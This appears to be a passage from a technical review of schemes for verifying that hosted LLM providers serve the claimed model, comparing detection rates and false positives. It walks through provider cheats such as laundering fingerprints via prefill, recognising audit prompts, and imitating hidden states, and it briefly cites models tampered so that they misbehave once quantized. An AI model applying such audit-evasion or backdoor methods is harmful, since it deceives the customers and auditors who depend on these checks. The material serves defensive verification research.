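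A pooled test's false positive rate is an average over setups, so an individual provider's rate can be higher or lower. Suppose a verifier takes equally many samples from the four vLLM setups and sets the threshold so that 1% of all the samples fail. If all the failures come from the single A100, a provider with that setup fails 4% of the time and the others never do. Something like this is likely for Qwen3-30B-A3B on large token samples, since the single A100 has by far the highest average score of the four. To keep the rate below 1% for every honest provider, the verifier would have to set the threshold using the noisiest setup it accepts.

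Karvonen and colleagues' sampling method also favours honest providers, because they drew tokens at random from all the answers in a setup. Tokens from a single answer are more alike, so averages over single answers would vary more and cross the same threshold more often.

Large samples are scarce as well. Each vLLM setup for Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 630,000 tokens. Half of them are used to train the classifier, and the rest make only 31 separate samples of 10,000 tokens. Even if none of the 31 failed, the upper bound on the false positive rate would be about 9%. Random draws that reuse tokens can produce a smoother curve, but they cannot replace new honest runs.

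Activation-DiFR can also mistake hardware differences for dishonesty. Karvonen and colleagues included a provider with the wrong sampling seed among their dishonest runs. The seed affects which tokens the provider picks, but not the model's hidden states for a given text, so a test of hidden states should do no better than chance. Yet Activation-DiFR reached an AUC of 0.85 from a single token for Qwen3-30B-A3B. They attribute such results to the experimental design, in which each dishonest provider uses one hardware setup while the honest pool mixes several, so the classifier partly learns to recognise hardware. The AUC falls to 0.51 when restricted to false positive rates below 1%. A strict threshold therefore protects an honest provider here from being penalised for its GPU, which could happen with a looser one.

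### The honest runs outside the baseline

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest baseline because they considered the scores too close to those of an FP8 KV cache to treat as harmless noise. Adding these runs to the baseline made an FP8 cache difficult to detect. They say users must decide whether such differences between implementations are acceptable.

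If anything, the comparison with an FP8 cache understates how badly the Hugging Face run scored. The run's average score is three times that of the FP8 cache, and also higher than that of 4-bit weights. A provider that served the right weights in bf16 through Hugging Face's software could therefore look worse on this measure than one that had cut the weights to a quarter of their size.

The criterion is also hard to apply consistently. The single-A100 runs stayed in the baseline, even though they have the same average score as the FP8 cache and a slightly higher 99th percentile. One practical reason to keep them is that vLLM on one A100 is an ordinary way to serve a model of this size. But then what counts as "honest" depends partly on which setups people commonly use, not only on how far their results are from the reference.

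The published false positive rate does not apply to a provider outside the accepted list. With more tokens, the provider's average score settles near its true value, and if that value is above the threshold, the provider fails almost every time.

The provider could avoid this by declaring its setup in advance, so that the verifier can calibrate on the same hardware and software if it has access to them. But a dishonest provider would then have a reason to declare the noisiest setup it can find. For example, a provider that claims to use Hugging Face's software for Qwen3-30B-A3B has a better chance of hiding an FP8 cache.

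Alternatively, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the verifier run one reference setup with a deliberate change, such as an FP8 KV cache, and accept any provider whose scores are no worse. The verifier then doesn't have to test every possible setup, and customers can understand which differences are allowed. However, based on the average scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the single A100 would be right at the limit and the Hugging Face run would still fail. Any provider could also quantize its cache without being penalized.

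A failed check may be better understood as evidence of a different setup than of fraud. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a paper on auditing hosted models, has a separate category, operational deviation, for honest vendors that use the claimed weights but differ in their inference engine, tokenization, batching or numerical kernels.

Some of these differences come from changes in the prompt rather than from rounding. Llama 3.2's chat template, which turns a conversation into the text that the model reads, normally inserts the current date. Cooper and colleagues found that when a comparison between GPUs ran over two calendar days, the change of date alone could make up to 37.6% of prompts appear to diverge. A verifier that rebuilds the prompt a day later could make the same mistake, so it should replay the exact tokens that the provider's model received.

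### The serving batch

Neither Ong and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues deliberately varied the serving batch. vLLM groups waiting requests automatically, so batch sizes probably changed during the DiFR runs and contributed some of the noise. But the results do not isolate this effect, and a job processing 2,000 queued prompts is not much like live traffic.

The closest measurement comes from *MarginGate* (2026), which describes a method for making a model's output independent of the batch. With Llama 3.1 8B, batching changed 0.48% of tokens when all the requests in a batch had the same prompt, and 0.53% when they had different mathematics problems. In both cases, tokens changed only where the model's top candidates were nearly tied. A check triggered only by these near-ties found every changed token in the mixed batches.

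These rates are similar to the total mismatch rate in the honest DiFR runs of the same model, which was a little under 1% of tokens. Tokens that were nearly tied would also receive low Token-DiFR scores. Changing the batch is therefore unlikely to make an honest provider of Llama 3.1 8B fail.

*MarginGate* compares only dense models, so the result may not apply to mixture-of-experts models, where other requests in the batch can also change which experts are used. No published test appears to measure how often this makes an honest provider fail a replay check.

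### Fixing the setup instead

Some schemes avoid the problem by requiring the provider and verifier to use identical setups. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) uses requests that specify the GPU architecture, driver version and software container. Verifiers rerun each request under the same conditions and require every byte of the answer to match. A provider that fails loses money it deposited as security.

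No threshold is needed, but the false positive rate now depends entirely on whether the specification covers everything that can affect the result. A detail such as the choice of kernel could easily be missed. On a single RTX 4090, Chen ran 8-bit models with two kernels that perform the same matrix multiplication and that vLLM uses in production. At each of three model sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, none of the eight answers was identical under the two kernels. vLLM chooses the kernel automatically, so an honest provider with the right GPU and model would have failed every time if vLLM had chosen a different kernel from the verifier's.

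Quantized models multiply their integer results by scale factors. Chen fixed this particular mismatch by restricting those factors to powers of two, which removes the rounding differences between the kernels. All eight answers then matched at all three sizes, with little measured loss of quality. However, the provider would have to serve a specially quantized model, and the experiment used only one type of GPU.

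*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* proposes recording the conditions of each run instead. It finds that vLLM and Hugging Face's software can reproduce their results exactly without slower deterministic settings if the verifier has the right information about the original run. For a busy server, that information would presumably include the composition of each batch.

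### Other chips and larger models

Both main sets of experiments used only NVIDIA hardware, and the largest model in the DiFR tests has 30 billion parameters. Newer work addresses some of these gaps, mostly with other verification schemes.

*VeriLLM* (2025) compared the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B on an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA RTX 5090. The differences were small enough to distinguish from those caused by a quantized copy. This is encouraging for verification across manufacturers, but the comparison covers only one small dense model, and DiFR's honest runs also agreed closely for models of that kind.

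*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports the first measurements of nondeterminism on Huawei's Ascend chips. It shows how much each token's probability varies between runs, which a verifier would need to know before setting a threshold. It does not test how often a replay check would reject an honest Ascend provider.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) tested an auditing method based on distances between logits, using models up to Llama 3 70B and two mixture-of-experts models. All its experiments ran on pairs of RTX 6000 Pro GPUs, so they provide little evidence about honest providers with other hardware, where Qwen3-30B-A3B caused trouble.

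Song reports the largest count of honest checks. His scheme wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication across five models on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Unlike the other schemes, it records the inputs to individual operations and recomputes each sampled operation from those inputs. Rounding errors therefore cannot build up from layer to layer, and a different choice of expert early in the model does not invalidate later comparisons.

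By the rule of three, this puts the false positive rate below about 1.6 per million blocks, if the blocks are independent. A proof in Song's stricter mode takes 315 samples. If each sample could fail at that rate and one failure were enough to reject the proof, up to 0.05% of honest answers would fail. Song's target is about one in a million honest answers, roughly 500 times lower. The measurements are consistent with that target but far too few to confirm it, so the scheme also relies on mathematical bounds on the rounding error of each operation.

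There appear to be no controlled tests of TOPLOC or the DiFR scores on honest runs from AMD, Google or Huawei chips. A verifier that encounters one of these chips could follow *TAO* (2025), which measures the normal error of each operation across several devices and then widens the limits by a safety margin. The margin protects honest providers whose hardware is somewhat noisier. But a margin wide enough to cover a case like the single A100, whose 99.9th percentile is more than five times that of the four-GPU runs, would also let the quantized models pass.

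## Which substitutions are detected, and after how many tokens?

A verifier can tolerate ordinary hardware noise and still detect substitutions that change the model's computed values much more than that noise does. TOPLOC detects a different model or a hidden instruction in the prompt within a single fingerprint of 32 tokens. Detecting quantization takes from a handful of tokens to several thousand, depending mostly on whether the provider sends fingerprints of its hidden states or only the answer. Some small changes remain undetected in a check of 10,000 tokens.

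The table lists the changes roughly from largest to smallest. The TOPLOC rows come from Ong and colleagues. The DiFR rows come from Karvonen and colleagues and are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of their three models. Where they published an AUC for each sample size, "tokens needed" is the smallest sample with an AUC of at least 0.99 at false positive rates below 1%.

| Change | Scheme | Tokens needed | False positive rate |
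|---|---|---|---|
| Different model | TOPLOC | 32 | 0 in the runs that set the limits |
| Hidden system prompt | TOPLOC | 32 | 0 in the runs that set the limits |
| Wrong sampling seed | Token-DiFR | 100 | below 1% |
| 4-bit weights | Activation-DiFR | 4 | below 1% |
| 4-bit weights | Token-DiFR | 1,000 | below 1% |
| FP8 KV cache | Activation-DiFR | 16 | below 1% |
| FP8 KV cache | Token-DiFR | 10,000 | below 1% |
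| FP8 weights | Token-DiFR | a few thousand | not stated |
| Random pick from the top two on 1% of tokens | Token-DiFR, tail-focused pooling | 10,000 | 1% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Token-DiFR, average score | not detected at 10,000 | below 1% |
| Light fine-tuning or a small prompt edit | TOPLOC | unknown | unknown |

### A different model or a hidden prompt

Ong and colleagues generated answers with one model and checked them against another, using Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 9B. Every fingerprint from a wrong model had at least 125 exponent mismatches out of 128, above the limit of 38. When the models were the same, no fingerprint had more than 19 mismatches.

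The gap is this wide because training determines which numbers in a hidden state become large. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to have their largest values at the same positions, even if their designs are similar. Llama 3.1 8B and INTELLECT-1 have similar layers and hidden states of the same length, yet at least 122 of their 128 largest values were at different positions. At those positions, the provider's polynomial gives arbitrary values, so almost no exponents match.

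Some swaps can be detected without a fingerprint. Gemma 2 has a larger vocabulary than the other three models, so its answers can contain token IDs that don't exist in the claimed model. Ong and colleagues left out these pairs because they fail verification automatically.

Karvonen and colleagues did not test replacing the model with a different one. Token-DiFR should need fewer tokens to detect that than to detect a 4-bit copy, because the copy's logits stay much closer to the original's.

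A provider can also run the right model and add its own instructions before the customer's text, for example to advertise a product. Ong and colleagues tried three such system prompts:

| Hidden instruction | Fewest exponent mismatches |
|---|---|
| Recommend a brand of vitamins when users ask about health | 95 |
| Avoid statements about homelessness or poverty | 74 |
| "Always praise tacos." | 67 |

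The verifier replays the answer without the hidden instruction. In the provider's run, every later token attends to that instruction, so even a four-token instruction changes the hidden states throughout the answer. The provider still used the correct weights, which explains why nearly half of the exponents matched in the closest case.

Ong and colleagues chose their limits after seeing the data, but that matters little here because any limit from 28 to 66 would have separated the honest runs from the runs with these three prompts. The choice of prompts matters more, since all three tell the model to say something noticeably different.

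### Four-bit weights

Quantization is harder to detect because the provider still runs an approximate copy of the right model, so the same values tend to be large and most exponents still match. With TOPLOC's fixed limits, a provider has a fair chance of going undetected. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) retested TOPLOC in *TensorCommitments* and found that it detected 97% of cases in which the provider skipped layers, 73% of those in which it replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, and only 62% of those in which it used 4-bit weights. They were promoting a rival scheme, but their result agrees with Karvonen and colleagues' view that TOPLOC's fixed limits are too loose for quantization.

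The DiFR schemes do better because they average scores over many tokens and use a threshold calibrated for the model. The table shows how detection improves for Qwen3-30B-A3B as the token sample grows. "Strict AUC" is the AUC at false positive rates below 1%.

| Scheme | Token sample | 4-bit weights: AUC | 4-bit weights: strict AUC | FP8 KV cache: AUC | FP8 KV cache: strict AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
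| Token-DiFR | 100 | 0.9776 | 0.7915 | 0.8317 | 0.5372 |
| Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.9768 | 0.9218 | 0.5866 |
| Token-DiFR | 1,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9786 | 0.7177 |
| Token-DiFR | 3,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9976 | 0.9302 |
| Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Activation-DiFR | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.9854 | 0.9507 | 0.5706 |
| Activation-DiFR | 4 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9836 | 0.6999 |
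| Activation-DiFR | 8 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9982 | 0.9294 |
| Activation-DiFR | 16 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9984 |

Karvonen and colleagues report in their abstract that 4-bit quantization is detected with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, or within 2 tokens using activations. Both results are ordinary AUCs, which average the share of dishonest samples caught across all false positive rates, including rates too high for any verifier to accept.

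A strict AUC of A means that the test catches about 2A − 1 of the dishonest samples, averaged over false positive rates from 0 to 1%. At 300 tokens the strict AUC is 0.9768, so the test catches about 95%. The 5% it misses lowers the ordinary AUC by only about 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, because false positive rates below 1% make up a hundredth of the range. This accounts for most of the gap between the ordinary AUC of 0.9993 and 1. To catch practically every dishonest sample, a verifier needs about 1,000 tokens, or 4 with Activation-DiFR.

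Karvonen and colleagues do not name the honest baseline behind these figures, but their other results show that it is the pool of four vLLM setups on A100s and H200s, with the dishonest provider on a single H200. A temperature of 1.1 goes undetected in these figures, which rules out the reference H200 setup alone, because they detected that temperature when provider and verifier both used that setup. The FP8 cache is detectable, which rules out a baseline that includes the Hugging Face runs, because adding those runs made the cache hard to distinguish. The headline figure therefore allows for some differences in hardware, and a verifier whose hardware matches the provider's should need fewer tokens.

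For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with a high AUC after 100 to 500 tokens.

Activation-DiFR needs so few tokens because every hidden state provides evidence, even when both sides choose the same token. Token-DiFR gets evidence only from mismatches. In 300 tokens of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 4-bit copy produces about 21 mismatches, and an honest provider using one A100 produces about 9. The sizes of the gaps add information, but the result still depends on a couple of dozen tokens.

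### Eight-bit caches and weights

Over 300 tokens, an FP8 KV cache causes about 12 mismatches, barely more than the 9 from an honest run on an A100. At strict thresholds, Token-DiFR detects only about 17% of FP8-cache samples of this length. The share rises to 44% at 1,000 tokens and 86% at 3,000. Activation-DiFR detects about 40% with 4 tokens and practically all with 16.

The FP8 cache is also easier to detect on the smaller models. Token-DiFR typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect it, and Activation-DiFR needed about 4 tokens on Llama 3.1 8B, using eight numbers per token.

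For FP8 weights, the evidence is thinner. Karvonen and colleagues write that Token-DiFR detects 8-bit quantization within a few thousand tokens, but their detection tables cover only the cache. Their score statistics do include FP8 weights. On all three models, the 99.9th percentile of scores is slightly lower than with an FP8 cache, and fewer tokens fall outside the verifier's filters:

| Model | Tokens outside the filters: FP8 cache | Same: FP8 weights |
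|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29% | 0.25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.28% | 0.21% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.40% | 0.27% |

A verifier will probably need at least as many tokens as for the cache, because the trace is slightly weaker. A few thousand seems realistic for the two smaller models. In 1,000 tokens, Llama with FP8 weights produces about 30 mismatches, compared with fewer than 10 in an honest run. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with pooled hardware, it would be safer to plan for 10,000 or more.

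TOPLOC's margin between FP8 and bf16 is small, so Ong and colleagues suggest that the verifier may have to estimate from its replay how unstable each answer is and set a separate limit for each. They have not tested this.

The claim to detect changes of precision with 100% accuracy concerns a different case, in which the provider promises 32-bit arithmetic but runs bf16. This substitution is easy to detect because one bf16 mantissa step equals 65,536 steps in 32-bit format. The bf16 runs were off by an average of at least 27,892 of the smaller steps, which is less than half a bf16 step but far above the limit of 256 for 32-bit runs. But most providers already promise bf16, so the result is little evidence that the method can detect the quantization that would save them money. A provider that promises bf16 but runs 32-bit arithmetic passes the check, though this harms nobody.

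*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) finds the same order of difficulty with another scheme, in which the provider releases short summaries of its computation. For three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the scheme reliably flagged both 8-bit and 4-bit copies of a 16-bit model. 4-bit copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model were harder to catch, and 8-bit copies often passed. At a 1% false positive rate, the test caught 45% of the 8-bit copies on general text, 11% on mathematics and 4% on code. Detection rates measured on one model or kind of text may therefore not apply to another.

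### Changes to the sampler

Activation-DiFR checks only hidden states, so at strict thresholds it detected a wrong seed or a wrong temperature no better than chance. Token-DiFR can detect such changes, but its results are very uneven.

A wrong seed is the easiest. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Token-DiFR reaches a strict AUC of 0.87 with 30 tokens and 0.998 with 100.

A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 is much harder to detect. Both sides use the same noise g, but the provider multiplies it by 1.1. If the provider picks token t where the verifier would pick v, then

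ℓ(t) + 1.1 × g(t) ≥ ℓ(v) + 1.1 × g(v).

Rearranging this gives a limit on the Token-DiFR score:

s = ℓ(v) + g(v) − ℓ(t) − g(t) ≤ 0.1 × (g(t) − g(v)).

Two noise values are rarely more than about 5 apart, so the score rarely exceeds 0.5 unless the verifier's filters exclude the token. This agrees with measurements on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where only one in 10,000 finite scores from the faulty run exceeded 0.51, while one in 100 from the honest A100 run exceeded 0.61.

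Averaging fails on the pooled baseline, even with 10,000 tokens. The ordinary AUC reaches 0.77, but the strict AUC stays at 0.4975, the lowest value the rescaled measure can take, which means the test caught no faulty sample at any threshold with a false positive rate below 1%. This is probably because the faulty run scores higher than three of the four honest setups but lower than the single A100, which would give an ordinary AUC of about 0.75. If so, a larger sample would not help, because the A100's average would still be higher.

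With a matched H200 baseline, a few thousand tokens are enough for detection. With the pooled baseline, a verifier can use cross-entropy instead. Tail-focused pooling should also help, although Karvonen and colleagues demonstrated it only for the sampling bug. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so the provider's top-p group includes more tokens than the verifier's. In 10,000 tokens, about 40 fall outside the verifier's filters, compared with about 11 for the honest A100.

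If the provider lowers top-p from 0.95 to 0.85, it chooses from a smaller group of tokens and never returns one that the verifier's filters exclude. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score still rises from 0.00 to 0.03, close to the 0.04 of a 4-bit copy. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it rises to 0.02, the same as the honest A100's score. Cross-entropy could also help here, but only if the verifier treats unusually low values as suspicious. For Llama, cross-entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.37. After about 50 tokens, the random error in the average is as large as this shift.

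The simulated bug picks randomly from the top k tokens 1% of the time, so it affects only about 100 tokens in a sample of 10,000. With k = 2, about half of those picks are the most likely token. Token-DiFR detected the bug on Llama 3.1 8B for both k = 2 and k = 32 with modest samples. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with pooled hardware, averaging did worse than cross-entropy for k = 32, and the verifier needs cross-entropy or tail-focused pooling to detect k = 2.

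### Fine-tuned variants and small prompt edits

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small amount of new data, for example to make it favour certain opinions. Because training starts from the original weights, light fine-tuning should leave most of the large activations in place. The wrong models in the TOPLOC experiments were all trained separately from the claimed ones, so we can't infer from their 125 mismatches whether TOPLOC would detect a fine-tuned copy. Ong and colleagues warn that slight weight updates and minor prompt changes are significantly harder to detect, and they give no detection rates for them.

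The closest measurement from 2026 comes from *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, which tests models tampered with so that, once quantized, they refuse harmless requests, insert chosen content or write vulnerable code. To keep Token-DiFR from also flagging clean 4-bit copies, the study recalibrated the test on honest runs at the same 4-bit precision. The recalibrated test flagged every tampered copy and no clean one across three small models and two 4-bit formats.

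This is encouraging, because quantization noise no longer hid the altered weights. But the attacks were all designed to change behaviour markedly, so the result does not show how light a fine-tune the test can detect. The verifier also has to know which precision the provider uses.

The main evidence on small prompt edits comes from attacks designed to fool TOPLOC. Baser and colleagues searched for edits, such as a swapped name or adjective, that altered the answer's meaning but left the largest activations almost unchanged. TOPLOC missed many of them. Edits not designed to fool the check would probably be easier to detect, but how much easier is an open question.

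### One answer or a provider's traffic

Karvonen and colleagues recommend samples of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for Token-DiFR. A sample of 10,000 tokens is about twenty answers of 500 tokens each. They note that the verdict applies to the whole sample, so an average score above the threshold is evidence that something about the provider's service differs from the specification, but it doesn't show which answers were affected.

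Passing the check also doesn't show that every answer was generated with the correct weights. A provider could generate one of the twenty answers with 4-bit weights and the rest correctly. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 4-bit model scores about 0.05 on average, so this answer would add only 0.05/20 = 0.0025 to the sample's average. An honest provider with one A100 averages 0.02, eight times as much.

Collecting more tokens helps only up to a point. If the provider alters a share ρ of its answers, the average shifts by ρ times as much as it would if every answer were altered. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so the verifier needs about 1/ρ² times as many tokens to detect the smaller shift. At ρ = 10%, a change that normally takes 1,000 tokens to detect takes about 100,000. More tokens do not reduce the differences between honest setups. If those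 differences are larger than the shift, a test based on the average cannot detect the change with any number of tokens.

The verifier can avoid this dilution by judging each answer separately, if one answer contains enough evidence. TOPLOC needs 32 tokens to detect a different model, and Activation-DiFR needs 4 to 16 to detect quantization. If a provider quantizes the model for 10% of its answers, about 10% of all its answers would then fail the check.

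At strict thresholds, Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights in about 95% of 300-token samples. Those samples mix tokens from many answers, so the rate for one real answer of that length is probably lower. Detecting an FP8 cache takes far more than 300 tokens.

A customer choosing between providers can rely on pooled scores, because a systematic change affects all the traffic. But a customer disputing a particular answer, such as an incorrect medical summary, needs evidence from that answer. For small deviations such as an FP8 cache, the customer has to ask the provider to record hidden-state fingerprints as it generates the text. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining these fingerprints with Token-DiFR to check the sampling as well.

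## What does a passed check leave unproven?

The detection rates for hidden-state fingerprints apply only if the provider takes the fingerprints from the run that generated the answer. A dishonest provider can generate the text with a cheaper model, then run that text through the claimed model in a prefill pass to get the fingerprints. These fingerprints match the verifier's as closely as an honest provider's would, because the provider and the verifier have done the same computation.

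### Consistency and authorship

The final hidden state at position t depends on the weights W, the prompt x and the answer's tokens y up to that position:

h(t) = F(W, x, y₁, …, yₜ).

This formula doesn't record how the provider chose the tokens, so every possible text has a passing fingerprint, including a paragraph copied from a newspaper. A match shows that someone ran the claimed model over the text, but not that the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity".

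Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect a provider that generates text with a smaller model and uses the larger one only for prefill. They call this speculative decoding, but the standard algorithm rejects some of the smaller model's tokens, while this method accepts them all.

Singh presents LOGIC as a defence against this cheat because it checks positions in the answer, where a substitute's log-probabilities would differ from the claimed model's. This works if the operator reports the substitute's log-probabilities, but an operator can instead run the claimed model over the finished text and report that model's log-probabilities, which LOGIC will accept. TOPLOC has the same weakness. Its fingerprints cover the generated tokens as well as the prompt, although Singh describes it as checking only the prompt.

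### When the cheat still saves money

The usual reply is that the provider gains nothing, because it must still run the claimed model. Karvonen and colleagues write that it would use the same computation and memory it sought to save. Song argues that recomputing a compliant run afterwards takes at least as many resources as honest inference.

That is true of the number of arithmetic operations, but a provider pays for GPU time, and the same operations take less time in prefill. Karvonen and colleagues themselves say that prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decode. This speed reduces the GPU time the provider needs for the cover-up, as it does for the verifier's replay.

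Suppose prefill is r times cheaper per token than decode, and the substitute's decoding costs a share c of the claimed model's. The provider then saves this share of its decoding cost:

saving = 1 − 1/r − c.

| Substitute's decoding cost (c) | r = 5 | r = 3 | r = 2.3 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 57% | 47% | −10% |
| 30% | 50% | 37% | 27% | −30% |
| 50% | 30% | 17% | 7% | −50% |
| 80% | 0% | −13% | −23% | −80% |

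The ratio of 2.3 comes from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), which reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second for each node of eight H100 GPUs. The formula leaves out the memory for a second model and the compute the substitute uses to process the prompt, so the real savings are somewhat smaller, especially for long prompts with short answers.

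The reply therefore holds for mild cheats such as quantizing the KV cache, which probably saves too little to offset an extra pass. But it fails when the provider serves a much smaller model, the substitution that harms the customer most.

The ratio r depends on how busy the server is. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the GPU time per decoded token, for a dense model with short contexts on one GPU, as

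time = max(pN/(bB), 2N/C).

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, b the serving batch, B the memory bandwidth and C the arithmetic operations per second. The first term is the time to read the weights, which all requests in the batch share, and the second is the time for arithmetic. Prefill is limited mainly by arithmetic because it handles many tokens at once. The two terms are equal at b = pC/(2B), which is about 300 requests for 16-bit weights on an H100. With 60 requests in the batch, decoding takes about five times as much GPU time per token as prefill, but with 300, prefill no longer has an advantage.

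The cheat remains profitable on lightly loaded servers and in long conversations, where each request has a large KV cache to read. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that requests cannot share these reads, so a larger batch does not reduce the time they take per request. For Llama 3.1 8B with 8,000 tokens of context, each decoding step reads about a gigabyte of cache per request. This takes an H100 about 0.3 milliseconds, roughly 20 times as long as the arithmetic with the weights.

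All of this assumes the provider must send fingerprints with every answer. If it could send them after learning which answers the verifier had picked, it would need the extra pass only for those.

### What the choice of tokens adds

Jaghouar and colleagues added a check for this cheat to INTELLECT-2. Their validators examine the probabilities that the claimed model assigns to the returned tokens. In an honest run, most of these are near 1, with fewer at lower values. If a smaller model wrote the text, a second cluster appears near 0, from tokens that the claimed model would rarely generate. The check needs no seed. They give no error rates for it. It could miss a quantized copy, which would probably produce few such tokens, and a provider can shift the probabilities by adjusting the temperature, as it can with cross-entropy.

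Validators also guard against contributors who stop early to save work. The fingerprints of a shortened answer match up to the cut, so validators accept an answer only if it reaches the maximum length or ends with an end-of-text token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1. This rule must occasionally reject honest work, since correct sampling sometimes picks an end token whose probability is below that threshold.

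A fixed seed is a stronger remedy because it restricts the text itself. Apart from near ties, the claimed model then has only one possible answer to a given prompt. A cheap model's own answer will differ from it, and a later prefill pass with the claimed model cannot hide the difference. The provider could use that pass to find and replace the wrong tokens, but the customer would then receive the answer that the claimed model would have written. Song likewise calls generating with a cheap model and then prefilling the real one "laundering" if any token breaks the sampling rule, but legitimate speculative sampling if all of them comply.

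The protection depends on how many wrong tokens the verifier tolerates. By default, Song's scheme accepts an answer if fewer than half of its generated tokens break the sampling rule. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, a completely wrong seed changed only 15–24% of tokens. A substitute model whose tokens disagree about as often could generate the whole answer and stay under Song's default limit. A 10% limit would prevent this, but Song calculates that lowering all the scheme's limits to 10% would raise the samples per proof from 315 to 2,073 and require about 6.6 times the work. Token-DiFR's calibrated thresholds are much stricter, although small changes can still stay below them.

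### Checks that a provider can recognise

A customer can run Token-DiFR without a seed at temperature 0, but the provider can see the temperature in the request. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a malicious provider could serve the right model at temperature 0 and a degraded one at all other settings. A clean result at temperature 0 is therefore weak evidence against deliberate cheating, though it is good evidence against accidental faults, such as a wrong tokenization format, which would affect all traffic.

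A passed check on test prompts may not show which model handles ordinary requests. *Ventor-QTest* describes a provider that classifies each request, sending those that look like tests to the claimed model and the rest to a substitute. If auditors use a published list of prompts, the provider only has to look up each request in that list to pass every audit. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this benchmark evasion.

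A secret list of test prompts works for a while, but the prompts may leak or become recognisable through repeated use. Adding fresh random content to each prompt stops the provider from preparing answers, but the provider can still guess from the kind of question that the prompt is a test. It can also train a substitute to imitate the claimed model on known tests. For this reason, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* calls for audit prompts that look just like ordinary traffic.

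Running more tests does not help if the provider can recognise them. Suppose 1% of requests look like tests and the provider uses the advertised model for all of them. After 10,000 passed checks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate for test-like requests, but the checks give no bound for the other 99% of requests.

Replay can prevent a provider from using the advertised model only for tests, because the verifier can choose which ordinary answers to check after the provider has delivered them. The verifier needs a seed or a recorded fingerprint for every request and must choose answers in a way the provider cannot predict. Even then, a provider could treat customers who never check their answers differently from those who do, so one customer's results may not apply to another.

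### A smaller model that imitates the hidden states

A provider might substitute a smaller model, or a pruned copy of the claimed one, whose final hidden states resemble the original's. Ong and colleagues consider this unlikely. The logits come directly from the final hidden state, so a small model that reliably reproduced that state would perform as well as the large one. Since small models are generally less capable, they should not be able to do this.

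Ong and colleagues name one exception, a large model with too little training. Such a model makes poor use of its size, so a smaller one may be able to match it.

Their argument also applies to the whole hidden state, but the verifier sees only a fingerprint of it. TOPLOC records 128 of 131,072 numbers and allows 38 exponent mismatches, so an imitator could pass without reproducing everything that determines the logits. An Activation-DiFR fingerprint may contain only eight numbers per token, and if the projection matrix never changes, an imitator has to match only those eight. Using a new random matrix for each request would force the imitator to match the hidden state in every direction.

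The substitutes that clearly failed TOPLOC had not learned to imitate another model's hidden states, so the experiments do not show whether one that had would also fail. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) uses a different fingerprint, based on features that an interpretability tool extracts from hidden states. It goes further by testing attackers who make limited adjustments to a substitute, but it does not test attackers who retrain a whole model to fit the published features.

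The capability gap matters less on easy requests. A small model that fails at difficult mathematics may still match the large one on routine customer-service questions. Singh argues that a student model with statistically indistinguishable outputs is effectively equivalent in the contexts tested. The customer would then get equally good answers while paying for a larger model. Zhou and colleagues define service integrity by comparing distributions of answers, so this would not count as substitution under their definition. The risk is that the provider also uses the small model for harder requests, which the checks may seldom include.

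### Prompts that make an honest provider fail

Ong and colleagues warn that a customer could also cheat, by searching for prompts that make an honest provider fail the check. Such a prompt might cause severe cancellation early in the computation, and the rounding errors would carry over into the rest of a long answer. The customer might want a refund or hope to damage a competitor. Providers who deposit money as security could lose it over a false alarm.

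A low false positive rate on ordinary prompts does little to protect an honest provider from a customer who looks for prompts that fail the check. If the provider fails on one prompt in 10,000, a customer who finds such a prompt can send it repeatedly, and the provider may fail nearly every time. Ong and colleagues did not test how easy these prompts are to find, and they leave resistance to this attack as an open problem.

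Song's target for false rejections covers even hostile prompts, because the scheme's mathematical bounds on rounding error are meant to hold for any input. TOPLOC and DiFR set their thresholds from measurements on ordinary prompts, so their false rejection rates are not guaranteed for hostile ones.

A verifier using those schemes could replay a failed answer on a second trusted setup before penalising the provider. This requires one extra prefill pass per disputed answer. If the two trusted runs differ from each other as much as the provider's differs from them, the prompt is unstable and the failure is not evidence of substitution. That result would not clear the provider either, because the same instability could mask a real substitution.

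### Outside the scope of replay

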